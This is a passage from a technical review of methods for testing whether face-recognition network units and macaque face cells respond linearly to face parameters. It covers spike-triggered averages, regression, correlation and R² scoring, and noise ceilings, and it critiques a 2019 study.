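The STA points along Cw, which is the direction of w only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix or w is one of its eigenvectors (a direction that C stretches without turning). In the five-face example, the STA is (18/25, 0/25), or (0.72, 0). It lies along x and shows no dependence on y, although the true weights are 2 and −1, about 27° away.

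The denominator causes a separate problem in networks because activations before rectification, unlike spike counts, can be negative. If a unit's mean activation is close to zero, the STA becomes very large, and if the mean is negative, the STA points the opposite way.

The method comes from experiments in which C is a multiple of the identity. *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations* describes it as a standard tool for neurons stimulated with Gaussian white noise, where every parameter varies independently and by the same amount. With such stimuli, the STA finds the right direction even if the projection then passes through a fixed curve, such as rectification. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* corrects the STA for natural images by normalising it with the stimulus covariance matrix. Multiplying Cw by C⁻¹ gives back w, so the fully corrected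 STA is the least-squares solution up to a constant factor. That study stops the correction at a cutoff because dividing by very small variances amplifies noise.

Two regression methods also give the direction of the STA in extreme cases. As the ridge penalty grows, PPᵀ becomes small relative to λI, and the weights shrink towards zero while their direction approaches that of rPᵀ, which is the STA's direction for centred parameters. In the five-face example, the ratio of the two weights goes from −0.5 with no penalty to −0.25 at λ = 4, and approaches 0 as λ grows further. Partial least squares, which predicts from a few combinations of the parameters chosen for how strongly they vary with the response, uses this same direction as its first combination. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* applied three methods to the same 100 facial features: ordinary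 regression, partial least squares with five combinations, and a "classic face model" that multiplies the features by the responses and sums the results, much as the STA does. The paper describes the classic model's result as the direction that best captures the variation in the response, which is correct if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable.

PCA makes the parameters uncorrelated, but only within each group. Their variances still fall from the first component to the last, and the STA multiplies each weight by the corresponding variance. Fitting a separate slope for each of the 50 parameters would correct for the unequal variances, but the slopes would still be wrong for any parameters that were correlated.

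How much this costs depends on the unit. If the researcher predicts a perfectly linear unit from the projection onto its STA, the correlation between prediction and activation is

ρ = wᵀC²w / √(wᵀCw · wᵀC³w)

Take 50 uncorrelated parameters with variances v₁ to v₅₀, and a unit that draws equally on all of them once they are standardised, so that each contributes the same share of its variance. Its weights are then wⱼ = 1/√vⱼ, and the formula reduces to

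ρ = Σⱼvⱼ / √(50 Σⱼvⱼ²)

| Variance of parameter j | Score of the regression | Score along the STA |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falls as 1/j | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Falls as 1/j² | 1.00 | 0.22 |

These scores are calculated from the formula, assuming unlimited data, and not taken from a published experiment. They show how far the shortcut can mislead on a unit that is linear by construction. A unit with equal weights on the unscaled parameters would score higher, at 0.70 and 0.84 in the last two cases, because the leading components already dominate its activation. Passing the projection through a cubic, as the axis model does, would not raise the scores, because for normally distributed parameters the average activation is already a linear function of the STA projection.

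Papers on face cells have sometimes failed to distinguish the two axes. In *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, Bao and Tsao (2018) cite the 2017 macaque paper when they write that the STA alone can predict almost all of the explainable variance in a face cell's responses. But that paper's prediction result came from axes fitted by gradient descent, not from STAs. Later papers from the same group use regression. She and colleagues define a cell's preferred axis as the coefficients of a linear equation with an offset, and Shi and colleagues compute theirs with the least-squares formula.

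The STA also complicates the evidence for flat tuning. By the STA's formula, responses have zero correlation with position along any direction perpendicular to the STA in the data used to compute it. The 2,000-face data therefore could not have shown a slope in those directions. Chang and Tsao were looking for a bell-shaped curve, which the exemplar model predicts, and its absence was not guaranteed. Their grid of newly generated faces could have revealed a slope as well, so it was the more demanding test.

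When a unit is not linear, the direction fitted by regression can depend on how the stimuli are distributed. If the parameters are normally distributed, regression still recovers the axis of an axis-model unit, but skewed or clustered stimuli can tilt the fitted direction. Shi and colleagues checked for this by refitting on the 500 faces and 500 objects most typical of a normal distribution, and the contrast between the face and object axes remained.

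Dong and colleagues computed each network unit's axis as an STA on PCA parameters, and they describe no step that equalises the parameters' variances. In their results, the axis model did much worse than the linear model. An axis model with a freely fitted axis includes the linear model as a special case, so it cannot do worse on the stimuli used for fitting. A perfectly linear layer could also produce their result if its axes came from the STA.

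## Scoring the predictions with Pearson, Spearman and R²

For each unit, the researcher now has the activations the network produced on the held-out stimuli and the activations the regression predicted. Dong and colleagues compared the two with Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, then averaged each correlation over the units of a layer. A third score, held-out R², depends on the size of the errors and can be much lower for the same predictions.

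### Three scores for one set of predictions

Write yᵢ for the unit's actual activation on held-out stimulus i and ŷᵢ for the predicted one, with means ȳ and m. Pearson's correlation (r now stands for a correlation and no longer for an activation) is

r = Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √(Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σᵢ(ŷᵢ − m)²)

Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks. The smallest value in each list becomes 1, the next becomes 2 and so on, and equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy. If there are no ties among the n stimuli, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of stimulus i, the formula simplifies to

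ρ = 1 − 6Σᵢdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Held-out R² compares the squared errors with those of a predictor that always gives the mean:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose the regression predicts activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for five faces, and the unit's actual activations are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 10. The cross-products in the numerator of r sum to 19, and the sums of squared deviations are 10 for the predictions and 50 for the activations, so r = 19/√500 = 0.85. Only the third and fourth faces are out of order, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The squared errors sum to 27, of which 25 comes from the last face, so R² = 1 − 27/50 = 0.46. In the other rows of this invented example, the predictions change but the activations stay the same.

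| Predictions | r | ρ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 (5 added to each) | 0.85 | 0.90 | −1.04 |
| 0.2, 2.1, 4, 5.9, 7.8 (multiplied by 1.9, minus 1.7) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (same order, bent upwards) | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.22 |

Pearson's r does not change when the predictions are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. Chen (2026) proves this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* and notes that other increasing transformations generally do change r. Spearman's ρ stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation. R² is sensitive to all of these changes. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for neural recordings, therefore treats r as a measure of how well a prediction tracks its target, separately from how well it is calibrated.

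R², which hydrologists call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, ranges from minus infinity to 1, with 0 for predictions no better than the mean (*Kling-Gupta linear regression*, 2026). Software can differ in whether it uses the mean of the held-out stimuli, as in the formula above, or the mean of the fitting stimuli, which changes the score if the two means differ.

### Why r = 0.6 means at most 36% of the variance

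In the table, the best R² was 0.72, which is 0.85². No other scale or offset would have raised it further. The reason lies in an expansion of the squared error that Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect*, uses to study scores for weather forecasts. Write s_y and s_ŷ for the standard deviations of the activations and the predictions. Completing the square in the expansion gives

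R² = r² − (s_ŷ/s_y − r)² − ((m − ȳ)/s_y)²

Both subtracted terms are squares, so R² cannot exceed r². The two are equal only when the predictions have the same mean as the activations and a standard deviation r times as large. Accurate but imperfect predictions should therefore vary less than the activations.

If a unit has r = 0.6, the predictions explain at most 36% of its variance. Their root-mean-square error is at least √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times the error from guessing the mean every time. If the predictions vary as much as the activations do, the spread term lowers R² by a further 0.16, from 0.36 to 0.20.

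On the fitting stimuli, least squares with an offset sets both subtracted terms to zero, so R² = r². On held-out stimuli, a gap between R² and r² means that the predictions have the wrong spread or the wrong offset. Overfitting usually makes the predictions vary too much, while a heavy ridge penalty makes them vary too little. Offset errors are a particular risk when whole head angles are held out. If every prediction at 45° is too low by one standard deviation of the activations there, R² at that angle falls by 1.0 and r does not change. The hypothesis is that one linear function, offset included, holds for all the stimuli, so this error is a real failure that r alone would not reveal. It is best to report both r and R².

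Researchers sometimes read a correlation as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (2025) presents a model that predicts brain activity from films. The model's average correlation was 0.54 after dividing by the highest correlation the noisy data allowed. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but squaring 0.54 gives 29%.

### A unit that is linear up to its threshold

A ρ much higher than r suggests that the predictions put the stimuli in the right order but that the relationship between predicted and actual activity is curved. The comparison can miss curvature caused by rectification, because rectification also creates ties, which lower ρ.

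Return to the rectified unit whose weighted sum z is exactly linear in the parameters and normally distributed, now scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its activation is z − c when z is above a threshold c, and zero otherwise. With unlimited data, the regression's prediction is a straight-line function of z, so both scores can be worked out from z and the activation. Let q be the fraction of stimuli on which the unit is active and φ(c) the height of the normal curve at c. Then

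r = q/σ, where σ² = (1 + c²)q − cφ(c) − (φ(c) − cq)²

and σ² is the variance of the activation. With the threshold at the mean, q = 0.5 and σ² = 0.5 − 1/(2π), so r = 0.856.

For ρ, convert ranks to fractions between 0 and 1. The predictions have no ties, so their ranks are spread evenly, with a variance of 1/12. The activations have the same ranks as the predictions above the threshold. Below it, a fraction 1 − q of the stimuli all have an activation of zero and share one average rank. Merging them removes the variance within that group, which is (1 − q)²/12, and the group makes up 1 − q of the data. The remaining variance is (1 − (1 − q)³)/12. Because each activation rank is the average of the prediction ranks it stands for, the squared correlation equals the ratio of the two variances, and

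ρ = √(1 − (1 − q)³)

At q = 0.5 this gives 0.935. The table contains calculated values from the two formulas, not measurements from a network.

| Share of stimuli on which the unit is active | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 16% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The gap between ρ and r is clear when the unit is active half the time, small at 16% and gone at 10%, even though the threshold is the only nonlinearity in every row. So a ρ well above r suggests bending (or a few extreme activations), but similar values, such as those Dong and colleagues report, do not rule bending out. A unit whose only nonlinearity is its threshold and that is active on about one face in six would score 0.61, so it would look much like a unit that is only loosely related to the parameters.

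A scatter plot of activation against prediction distinguishes the two cases. The thresholded unit's points lie on a flat line followed by a sloping one, with no scatter around either. If there are too many units to plot, the share of activations that are exactly zero is worth reporting next to each correlation.

### Checks on the scores themselves

Researchers who describe units in short phrases, such as "responds to dogs", have a similar scoring problem. They use the description to predict the unit's activations and compare the prediction with the actual activations. Pearson's r on held-out inputs is still a common measure. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses it for units in language models.

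Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores with two sanity checks. They started from labels marking which inputs contain the concept that best fits a unit. In the first check, they deleted half the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. In the second, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding others at random, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version of both checks.

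| | Fell after labels were deleted | Fell after labels were added | Ability to pick out the correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99% of units | 100% of units | 0.88 |
| Spearman | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Pearson, on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose function was already known, such as those in a network's final classification layer. A value of 1 means every correct description outscored every incorrect one, and guessing would give about 0. Pearson had the best average of all the scores.

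Spearman did badly because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Ranking gives a difference between two negligible activations as much weight as a difference between two large ones, so the inactive majority determines the result. This applies only partly to an encoding regression, which predicts graded numbers rather than yes-or-no labels. A unit that is active for half the faces has no inactive majority, but if a unit is active for only 2% of them, the problem remains and ρ should not be the main score.

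To save effort, the version in the bottom row took half of its 50 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most, and r was no longer a reliable way to detect a description that was too broad. A researcher who tests the regression on the faces that activate a unit most, plus a few random ones, would get an r that depends on that selection, so the test set should be sampled from the stimuli without regard to activation. Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and passing them doesn't make r a test of linearity.

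*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports a milder effect of choosing between Pearson and Spearman. It matches groups of network features to score maps of tissue images. The typical matched group was active on 5.1% of the relevant image patches with Spearman, compared with 1.7% with Pearson. The gap between pathology networks and general image networks was also smaller with Spearman, at 0.072 instead of 0.126, but the ranking of the 11 networks changed little. Part of the difference may arise because the Pearson version used only active patches, while the Spearman version used all of them.

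### From one unit to a layer

The correlation should be computed across stimuli, separately for each unit. Some brain-prediction studies instead compute it across all recording sites for each stimulus, then average over stimuli. *StimFlow* (2026) shows that this can give a high score to a predictor that outputs each site's average regardless of the stimulus. The same would happen with network units. If the standard deviation of average activations across units were three times a typical unit's standard deviation across faces, this predictor would score about √(9/10) = 0.95.

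Chen gives an exact decomposition that can expose a high r that comes only from head turn, or from any other difference between groups of stimuli. Suppose the groups are head angles, and let η² and η̂² be the shares of variance in the activations and in the predictions that lie between angles. Then

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b ηη̂

where r_b is the correlation between the group averages and r_w is the correlation after subtracting each group's average. If angle accounts for 64% of the variance in both lists and the averages match perfectly, r is 0.64 even when r_w is zero, meaning that the regression cannot predict any difference between two people seen from the same angle. Chen's own groups were text passages. In a benchmark that mixed strongly activating passages with random ones, a rule that knew only their order in the file scored 0.227, while GPT-4, which had read the descriptions,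 scored 0.160. Chen found that rule after seeing the data, but any score that mixes groups has the same weakness. For faces, r_w is easy to compute and usually of more interest than the overall r.

Averaging over units hides their spread. A layer in which every unit has r = 0.6 and a layer in which half have 0.9 and half have 0.3 both get a mean of 0.6, but the first is uniformly mediocre and the second contains many nearly linear units. Their explained variance differs too. For any set of units,

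mean of r² = (mean of r)² + variance of r

so the limit on average explained variance is 36% in the first layer and 45% in the second. If no unit has a negative r, a mean of 0.6 is compatible with any limit from 36% to 60%, the latter when six units in ten are perfectly predictable and the rest are not predictable at all. The 36% limit holds for a single unit, and one should not apply it to a layer's mean r.

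Han and colleagues summarized their scores well when they predicted one network's units from another's, reporting the median r over 3,000 units with a boxplot of the spread. The median is also safer for R², since one unit with an R² of −20 can drag down the mean of a whole layer. Averaging R² also gives a barely active unit the same weight as a strongly varying one. A pooled R² instead adds up the squared errors and the variances over all units before dividing. For one unit with variance 100 and R² = 0.9 and another with variance 1 and R² = 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 and the pooled value is 0.89.

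Units with no variance on the held-out stimuli can shift the mean r considerably. If 100 of 500 units are silent and the other 400 average 0.6, the mean is 0.60 when the silent units are left out and 0.48 when they are scored as zero. Neither figure is quite right, because a unit that never responds is trivially a linear function with all its weights at zero. The researcher should count the silent units and also flag units that are active on only one or two held-out faces, because those faces largely determine the units' r.

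An average score can be stable even when the individual scores are not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of learned features in two language models and repeated the scoring with different random draws of examples. Mean scores stayed stable across most conditions, but for three of their four scores, including the one based on Pearson's r, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Scores from an encoding regression with a thousand test faces should be much more stable, because for roughly normal data the standard error of r is about (1 − r²)/√n. At r = 0.6, that is 0.02 with 1,000 faces and 0.09 with 50. A list of a layer's "most linear units" still needs checking on a second set of stimuli.

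### Significance

A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this large if the true correlation were zero. With many test stimuli, even a very small correlation can have a low p-value. At n = 1,000, r = 0.08 gives p = 0.01 but explains less than 1% of the variance. At n = 400, r must be about 0.13 to reach the same p-value.

Dong and colleagues report that more than 94% of each network's units had p-values below 0.01 under the linear model, which they accepted, and more than 80% did under the axis model, which they rejected as inadequate. The p-values therefore do little to distinguish the two models, so the argument has to rest on the size of the correlations. The usual calculation also assumes that the stimuli are independent, so the p-values are too small for a collection with many photographs of each person.

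Significance is more useful as a filter for noisy data. To find where in the brain there is any signal, the 2026 paper *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* compares the score of each voxel (a small volume in a brain scan) with 1,000 scores from shuffled data, corrects for the number of voxels, and maps only those that pass. In a network layer, the presence of signal is seldom in doubt, so the score is needed mainly to measure how much of each activation the linear function captures.

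### Noise ceilings

A recorded neuron's noise ceiling is the highest score that even a perfect model could expect. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it for responses averaged over n repetitions as

ceiling for r = √(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n))

where σ_s² is the variance that the stimuli cause and σ_η² is the noise variance of a single repetition. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, a perfect model would reach r = 0.45 on single repetitions, 0.71 on averages of four and 0.95 on averages of 40.

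The noise-free response is unknown, so researchers must estimate the ceiling, often from two halves of the repetitions, as in the macaque experiment. If h is the correlation between the two half-averages, the estimate is √(2h/(1 + h)). In the example with four repetitions, h is 1/3 and the formula gives the correct ceiling of 0.71. Leaving out the square root gives the ceiling for explained variance. Maier and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Bree and colleagues showing that many researchers treat a reliability figure as the maximum correlation when it is a limit on R². The macaque ceiling of 71.1% is a share of variance and corresponds to a correlation of 0.84.

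Maier and colleagues also found that the standard estimators underestimate the ceiling in various settings. One estimator treats all variation between repetitions as noise, including reproducible changes in how strongly the cell responds. Underestimating the ceiling makes the model's corrected score too high. If r is 0.56 and the true ceiling is 0.8, the corrected score should be 0.70, but an estimated ceiling of 0.7 raises it to 0.80. Pospisil (2021), in *The estimation and explanation of tuning curves in intermediate visual areas*, develops estimators that correct for how variability between repetitions affects the correlation between a noiseless model and a neuron.

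The ceiling on r is 1 for a deterministic network tested on generated stimuli, so the same r means different things for a neuron and a unit. An r of 0.6 amounts to 72% of the explainable variance for a neuron with a ceiling of 0.71, but for a unit it leaves at least 64% of the variance unexplained, none of which is noise.

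## The 2019 test on face-recognition networks

Dong and colleagues applied the test to six face-recognition networks built by other groups. The oldest, DeepID, has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. VGG-Face has 13 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. ResNet-Face, SphereFace and ArcFace all derive from ResNet, a design with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. Light-CNN has 29 layers and was designed to learn from sets of photographs in which many labels are wrong. In VGG-Face, the test covered layers 13, 14 and 15, the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected ones. In the other five networks, it covered only the last fully connected layer. The test excluded the final classification layer, which has one unit per person.

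The faces came from Multi-PIE, LFW and MegaFace. The 17,430 Multi-PIE images all show neutral expressions. LFW has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and the MegaFace subset had 50 photographs each of 40 men and 40 women. Pose, lighting and expression were uncontrolled in both. The networks received each face as an image redrawn from its 50 parameters.

### Encoding scores

On Multi-PIE, Dong and colleagues tested only VGG-Face. It had been trained to identify other people, so they retrained it on the redrawn faces. In one version they retrained only the classification layer, leaving layers 13 to 15 unchanged, and in the other they retrained every layer. In both versions, the mean Pearson and Spearman correlations were about 0.6 in layer 14 and close to 0.4 in layer 15.

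They tested all six networks on LFW and MegaFace without retraining. Most mean correlations were above 0.4, and those for the four newer networks (ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace) were close to 0.6 or higher.

Dong and colleagues call these correlations strong. They conclude that face-recognition networks "could be considered as a linear model in a 50-D parameter space". Because networks of different designs gave similar results, they think this is probably "an inherent property of face recognition DNNs in general". They also take the results as support for the idea that a recognition network recovers the variables that generated the image. They suggest training simpler networks to predict those variables directly.

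The scores are too low to support the first of these conclusions. Even at r = 0.6, a linear function explains at most 36% of a unit's variance, and at r = 0.4 at most 16%. If r had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across a layer's units, a linear function would explain at most 38% of a unit's variance on average.

Because the networks saw redrawn faces, the unexplained variance must come from nonlinear dependence on the same 50 numbers or from error in the fitted weights. With 3,600 independent fitting images, which is nine tenths of the MegaFace subset, error in the weights would add only about 1.4% to the unexplained variance. The MegaFace images are not independent, since they show only 80 people, but the Multi-PIE and LFW fits used more images or far more people. So most of the units' dependence on the 50 numbers is probably nonlinear.

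The linear part seems to be real. On Multi-PIE, and perhaps on MegaFace, some of the score could come from memorising people who appear in both the fitting and test sets. LFW is much less open to this problem because it averages only 2.3 photographs per person. With 5,749 people, a fit that only memorised them would score about 0.1. The newer networks scored about as well on LFW as on MegaFace.

The linear part's role in recognising faces is less clear. Dong and colleagues report no score for an untrained network, for raw pixels or for a network trained on something other than faces. Without these, a score of 0.6 could reflect the face generator, or convolutional networks in general, as easily as it reflects training on faces. Three of the six network designs also derive from ResNet, which limits their diversity. Retraining every layer of VGG-Face made it considerably better at naming the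 Multi-PIE faces but hardly changed the encoding scores, which would be surprising if linearity were the basis of its skill.

### Differences between layers and networks

The drop from about 0.6 to about 0.4 between layers 14 and 15 counts somewhat against the idea that the network gradually recovers the generating variables, because the fit should then improve towards the output, or at least hold steady. Dong and colleagues do not discuss the drop, but they note that the linear model tends to fit newer networks better.

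Rectification could explain both patterns. In VGG-Face, a ReLU follows each fully connected layer, whereas SphereFace, ArcFace and the Dlib version of ResNet usually output their last layer without one. A unit that is perfectly linear except for its threshold can score 0.6 or 0.4, depending on how often it is active. If the scores for VGG-Face come from rectified values, part of the newer networks' advantage may come from the lack of a ReLU after their last layer.

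One remark in the paper counts against this explanation. After fitting the linear model, Dong and colleagues also passed its predictions through a third-order polynomial, as in the macaque study, and found that this made no difference. If thresholds were the main source of nonlinearity, it should have made a large one. For a unit that is linear apart from its threshold c, as in the earlier calculation of r and ρ, the share of variance that the best cubic curve explains is

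(q² + φ(c)²/2 + c²φ(c)²/6) / σ²

with the same q, φ(c) and σ² as before. The first term is what a straight line explains, and the other two are what the quadratic and cubic terms add. For a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, the unit is active on 16% of faces. A straight line then explains 37% of its variance and the cubic explains 94%, so r should rise from 0.61 to 0.97.

The remark includes no numbers or list of the networks it covers, so it isn't conclusive. Taken at face value, it means most of the missing variance involves more than one direction in the parameter space. For example, the effect of a wider jaw on a unit might depend on which way the head is turned. A curve applied to a single weighted sum can't capture this kind of interaction.

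### Reconstructed faces

To test decoding, Dong and colleagues predicted the 50 parameters from a layer's activations and drew a face from those predictions. They showed one example face from Multi-PIE and one from MegaFace, each reconstructed from several layers or networks, and judged the reconstructions similar to the originals. They gave no decoding score.

Similarity between the reconstructed and original faces is a weak test here. All the faces come from one generator and lack hair and background, so a decoder that recovered only head angle, lighting and skin tone could produce a convincing likeness. A held-out R² for each parameter would show whether the decoder had also recovered the features that distinguish people.

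The macaque study, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, did report explained variance for each parameter. It also measured resemblance by showing 78 people online a reconstruction beside the original face and a distractor, and asking which face the reconstruction looked more like. People picked the original 88.3% of the time when the distractor was chosen at random, but only 69.6% of the time when it was the closest match to the reconstruction among 39 other faces. Guessing would give 50%. A reconstruction can therefore look right mainly because the distractor doesn't closely resemble it.

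### Recognition accuracy

Dong and colleagues also used recognition as an indirect test of the linear model. They replaced each layer's activations with the linear model's predictions, trained a linear classifier on those predictions to identify the 249 people in Multi-PIE, and compared its accuracy with that of the retrained VGG-Face.

| Fitting images for each person | Test images | Only the classification layer retrained | All layers retrained |
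|---|---|---|---|
| −30°, −15°, 0°, 45° | −45°, 15°, 30° | 72.70% | 83.73% |
| −30°, −15°, 0°, 30°, 45° | −45°, 15° | 75.74% | 88.05% |
| Six random lighting conditions | The other four | 99.54% | 99.01% |
| −45°, 15°, 30° | −30°, −15°, 0°, 45° | 58.78% | 72.33% |
| Three random head angles | The other four | 61.71% | 81.90% |

The classifiers trained on predictions for layers 14 and 15 did about as well as the network or better, and those trained on predictions for layer 13 came close in most cases. Dong and colleagues treat this as evidence that the linear model captures the network's representation, and suggest that the result might help in designing recognition systems.

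But the result says very little about the network. A linear classifier gives each person k a score by multiplying the activations by a set of weights θₖ. When the activations are the linear model's predictions, Tp + b for a face vector p, the score is

θₖᵀ(Tp + b) = (Tᵀθₖ)ᵀp + θₖᵀb

which is a weighted sum of the 50 parameters plus a constant. Whatever T contains, the classifier is a linear classifier on the face vectors. If the rows of T span all 50 dimensions, it can give the parameters any weights it likes, so filling T with random numbers would allow the same classifications. The network can affect the outcome only through the penalty on large weights used in training, which makes some solutions cheaper than others.

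The results fit this reading. The linear model predicts layer 15 much less well than layer 14, yet the classifiers for both layers matched or beat the network. If accuracy depended on how well the linear model predicted a layer's activity, the classifier for layer 15 should have done worse.

The comparison does show that 50 numbers are enough to tell these 249 people apart about as well as VGG-Face could, which is a respectable result for the active appearance model. The version of VGG-Face with only its last layer retrained is itself a linear classifier on the 4,096 activations of layer 15. The redrawn faces contain no information beyond the 50 numbers, so the network had no extra evidence. Its inputs were also hairless faces instead of the photographs it was built for. The comparison is a weak basis for a new recognition system because everyone in the test sets was also in the fitting sets.

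### Verification by distance

Verification is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. Dong and colleagues tested it on 6,000 pairs from LFW and 6,000 from MegaFace, half of them matched. They classified a pair as the same person if the distance between the two images' activations was below a threshold. They did this with each network's real activations and again with the linear model's predictions, and the results were close for all six networks.

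This is better evidence, because no classifier comes between the predictions and the answer to reweight the parameters. For two faces with vectors p₁ and p₂, the offset b cancels, and the squared distance between the predictions is

(p₁ − p₂)ᵀTᵀT(p₁ − p₂)

The 50 × 50 matrix TᵀT comes from the network. It determines how much a difference in each parameter counts.

Suppose there are only two parameters, lighting and jaw width, and the entries of TᵀT are 0.04 for lighting, 1 for jaw width and 0 elsewhere. Two pictures of the same person differ by 3 in lighting and 0.2 in measured jaw width. Pictures of two different people differ by 0.2 in lighting and 1.5 in jaw width. By ordinary distance between the face vectors, the same-person pair is further apart, at 3.0 compared with 1.5. With the network's weighting, the distances are 0.63 and 1.50, so a threshold of 1 classifies both pairs correctly.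 If the real T works like this, the linear part of the network's response retains information useful for identifying people.

Establishing that would also require a comparison with the plain distance between the face vectors, which Dong and colleagues don't report. If plain distance did equally well, the network's weighting would have added nothing. A random T would be another useful comparison, since with many rows it makes TᵀT nearly proportional to the identity matrix and so gives nearly the plain distance. They also say that an experiment on picking out the matching person from a set of images agreed with the other results, but they omit the details for lack of space.

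### Why the axis model appeared to fail

For the axis model, Dong and colleagues computed each unit's STA, projected every face vector onto it to get a single number x, and fitted the four coefficients of a cubic:

r = a + βx + γx² + δx³

The scores were below 0.25 in most cases on Multi-PIE and close to 0.25 on LFW and MegaFace. Faces reconstructed with this model looked very different from the originals. Recognition and verification were also worse, although recognition declined less on the lighting split, where the fitting images include every head angle in the test set. They concluded that networks resemble the macaque's face cells at a "coarse-grained" level, because both are linear, but differ at a "finer-grained" level, because the axis model fits only the cells.

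This comparison requires the same axis model in both cases, but the models differed. Chang and Tsao write in their methods section that they fitted the axis and the cubic together by gradient descent, so the axis in their prediction test could differ from the STA. It is easy to mistake that axis for the STA because elsewhere in the paper they call the axis onto which a cell projects faces the "STA" axis.

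A model with a free axis becomes the linear model when its quadratic and cubic coefficients are zero, so it cannot do worse on the stimuli used for fitting. Overfitting could lower its score slightly on held-out stimuli, but with thousands of images, two or three extra coefficients per unit cannot lower it from 0.6 to 0.25.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the linear model did better than the axis model because it has many more fitted parameters. In their study, a regression fits 51 numbers per unit for the linear model and only four for the axis model. But the macaque study used a version of the axis model that has more free coefficients than the linear model.

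Their remark about the polynomial also undercuts the conclusion. A linear prediction passed through a cubic is an axis model, with the regression weights as its axis. They found that this model fit the networks as well as the linear model did, so the axis model's failure in their test came from using the STA as the axis.

The STA's known bias could also produce a failure of about this size. The error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with every linear function of the parameters, so if we ignore the cubic, a unit's correlation with its STA projection equals the linear model's score multiplied by the correlation between the linear prediction and the STA projection. Suppose the appearance parameters, which add up brightness over thousands of pixels, have far larger variances than the shape parameters, and the appearance variances fall as 1/j from the first component to the 25th. For a unit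 that draws equally on all 50 standardised parameters, the correlation between the linear prediction and the STA projection is then 0.43. A linear score of 0.6 would become 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26 with the STA as the axis.

The variances in this example are invented, and the close match to the reported 0.25 is partly luck. Still, the result could arise without any difference between networks and brains. Refitting with a free axis, or with parameters that are uncorrelated and equally variable, would settle the question.

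The results do hint at a different contrast with the macaque, in that the networks appear less linear than the face cells. The axis model explained 80% of the explainable variance in the cells, while a linear score of 0.6 corresponds to at most 36% in a noise-free unit. But the stimuli were very different, because the monkeys saw frontal faces without the changes of head angle and lighting in Dong and colleagues' collections. On the same frontal faces, the axis model also did well on Chang and Tsao's own small network, although that network was unusually favourable to a linear fit. Repeating the 2019 test on the frontal Multi-PIE images alone, with some people held out, would be an easy way to find out how much of the nonlinearity comes from head angle.

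### The same kind of face space, layer by layer

In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) used the same kind of 50-parameter face space to compare networks with macaque face patches. Their main network, AlexNet-Face, has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it to identify 2,622 people, and it classified 72.78% of held-out images correctly. They also tested VGG-Face, the one network that both studies used.

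They built the face space from 200 frontal photographs and sampled 2,000 faces from it, with all 50 parameters independent and equally variable. Under these conditions the STA of a linear unit points along its weights, so the flaw in the 2019 axis test does not affect this study. They analysed only face-selective units, those whose average response to faces was at least twice their average response to other objects.

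For each unit they computed the shape preference index (positive for shape, negative for appearance).

| | Mean shape preference index |
|---|---|
| AlexNet-Face, layer 1 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet-Face, layer 3 | −0.04 |
| AlexNet-Face, layer 5 | −0.15 |
| AlexNet-Face, layer 7 | −0.27 |
| Macaque middle face patch (ML) | 0.29 |
| Macaque anterior face patch (AM) | −0.19 |

An index of −0.27 means that the shape part of the STA is a little over half as long as the appearance part. Raman and Hosoya suggest that shape may matter relatively little for telling people apart, so training puts little weight on it. The 2019 scores combine all 50 parameters. If the upper layers of the six networks also respond more to appearance than to shape, much of a score of 0.6 could come from the appearance parameters, which are already close to linear in the pixels.

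The upper layers were also more tolerant of head angle. Raman and Hosoya built a matching face space for profile views, computed a second STA for each unit, and correlated the frontal and profile STAs across units. The mean correlation rose from 0.078 in layer 1 to 0.22 in layer 7, compared with 0.31 in AM. Even in the top layer, a unit's weights for frontal faces poorly predict its weights for profiles. Multi-PIE goes only to 45°, where Raman and Hosoya found somewhat better agreement than at full profile. Still, using a single set of weights for every angle may partly explain why the 2019 scores are no higher.

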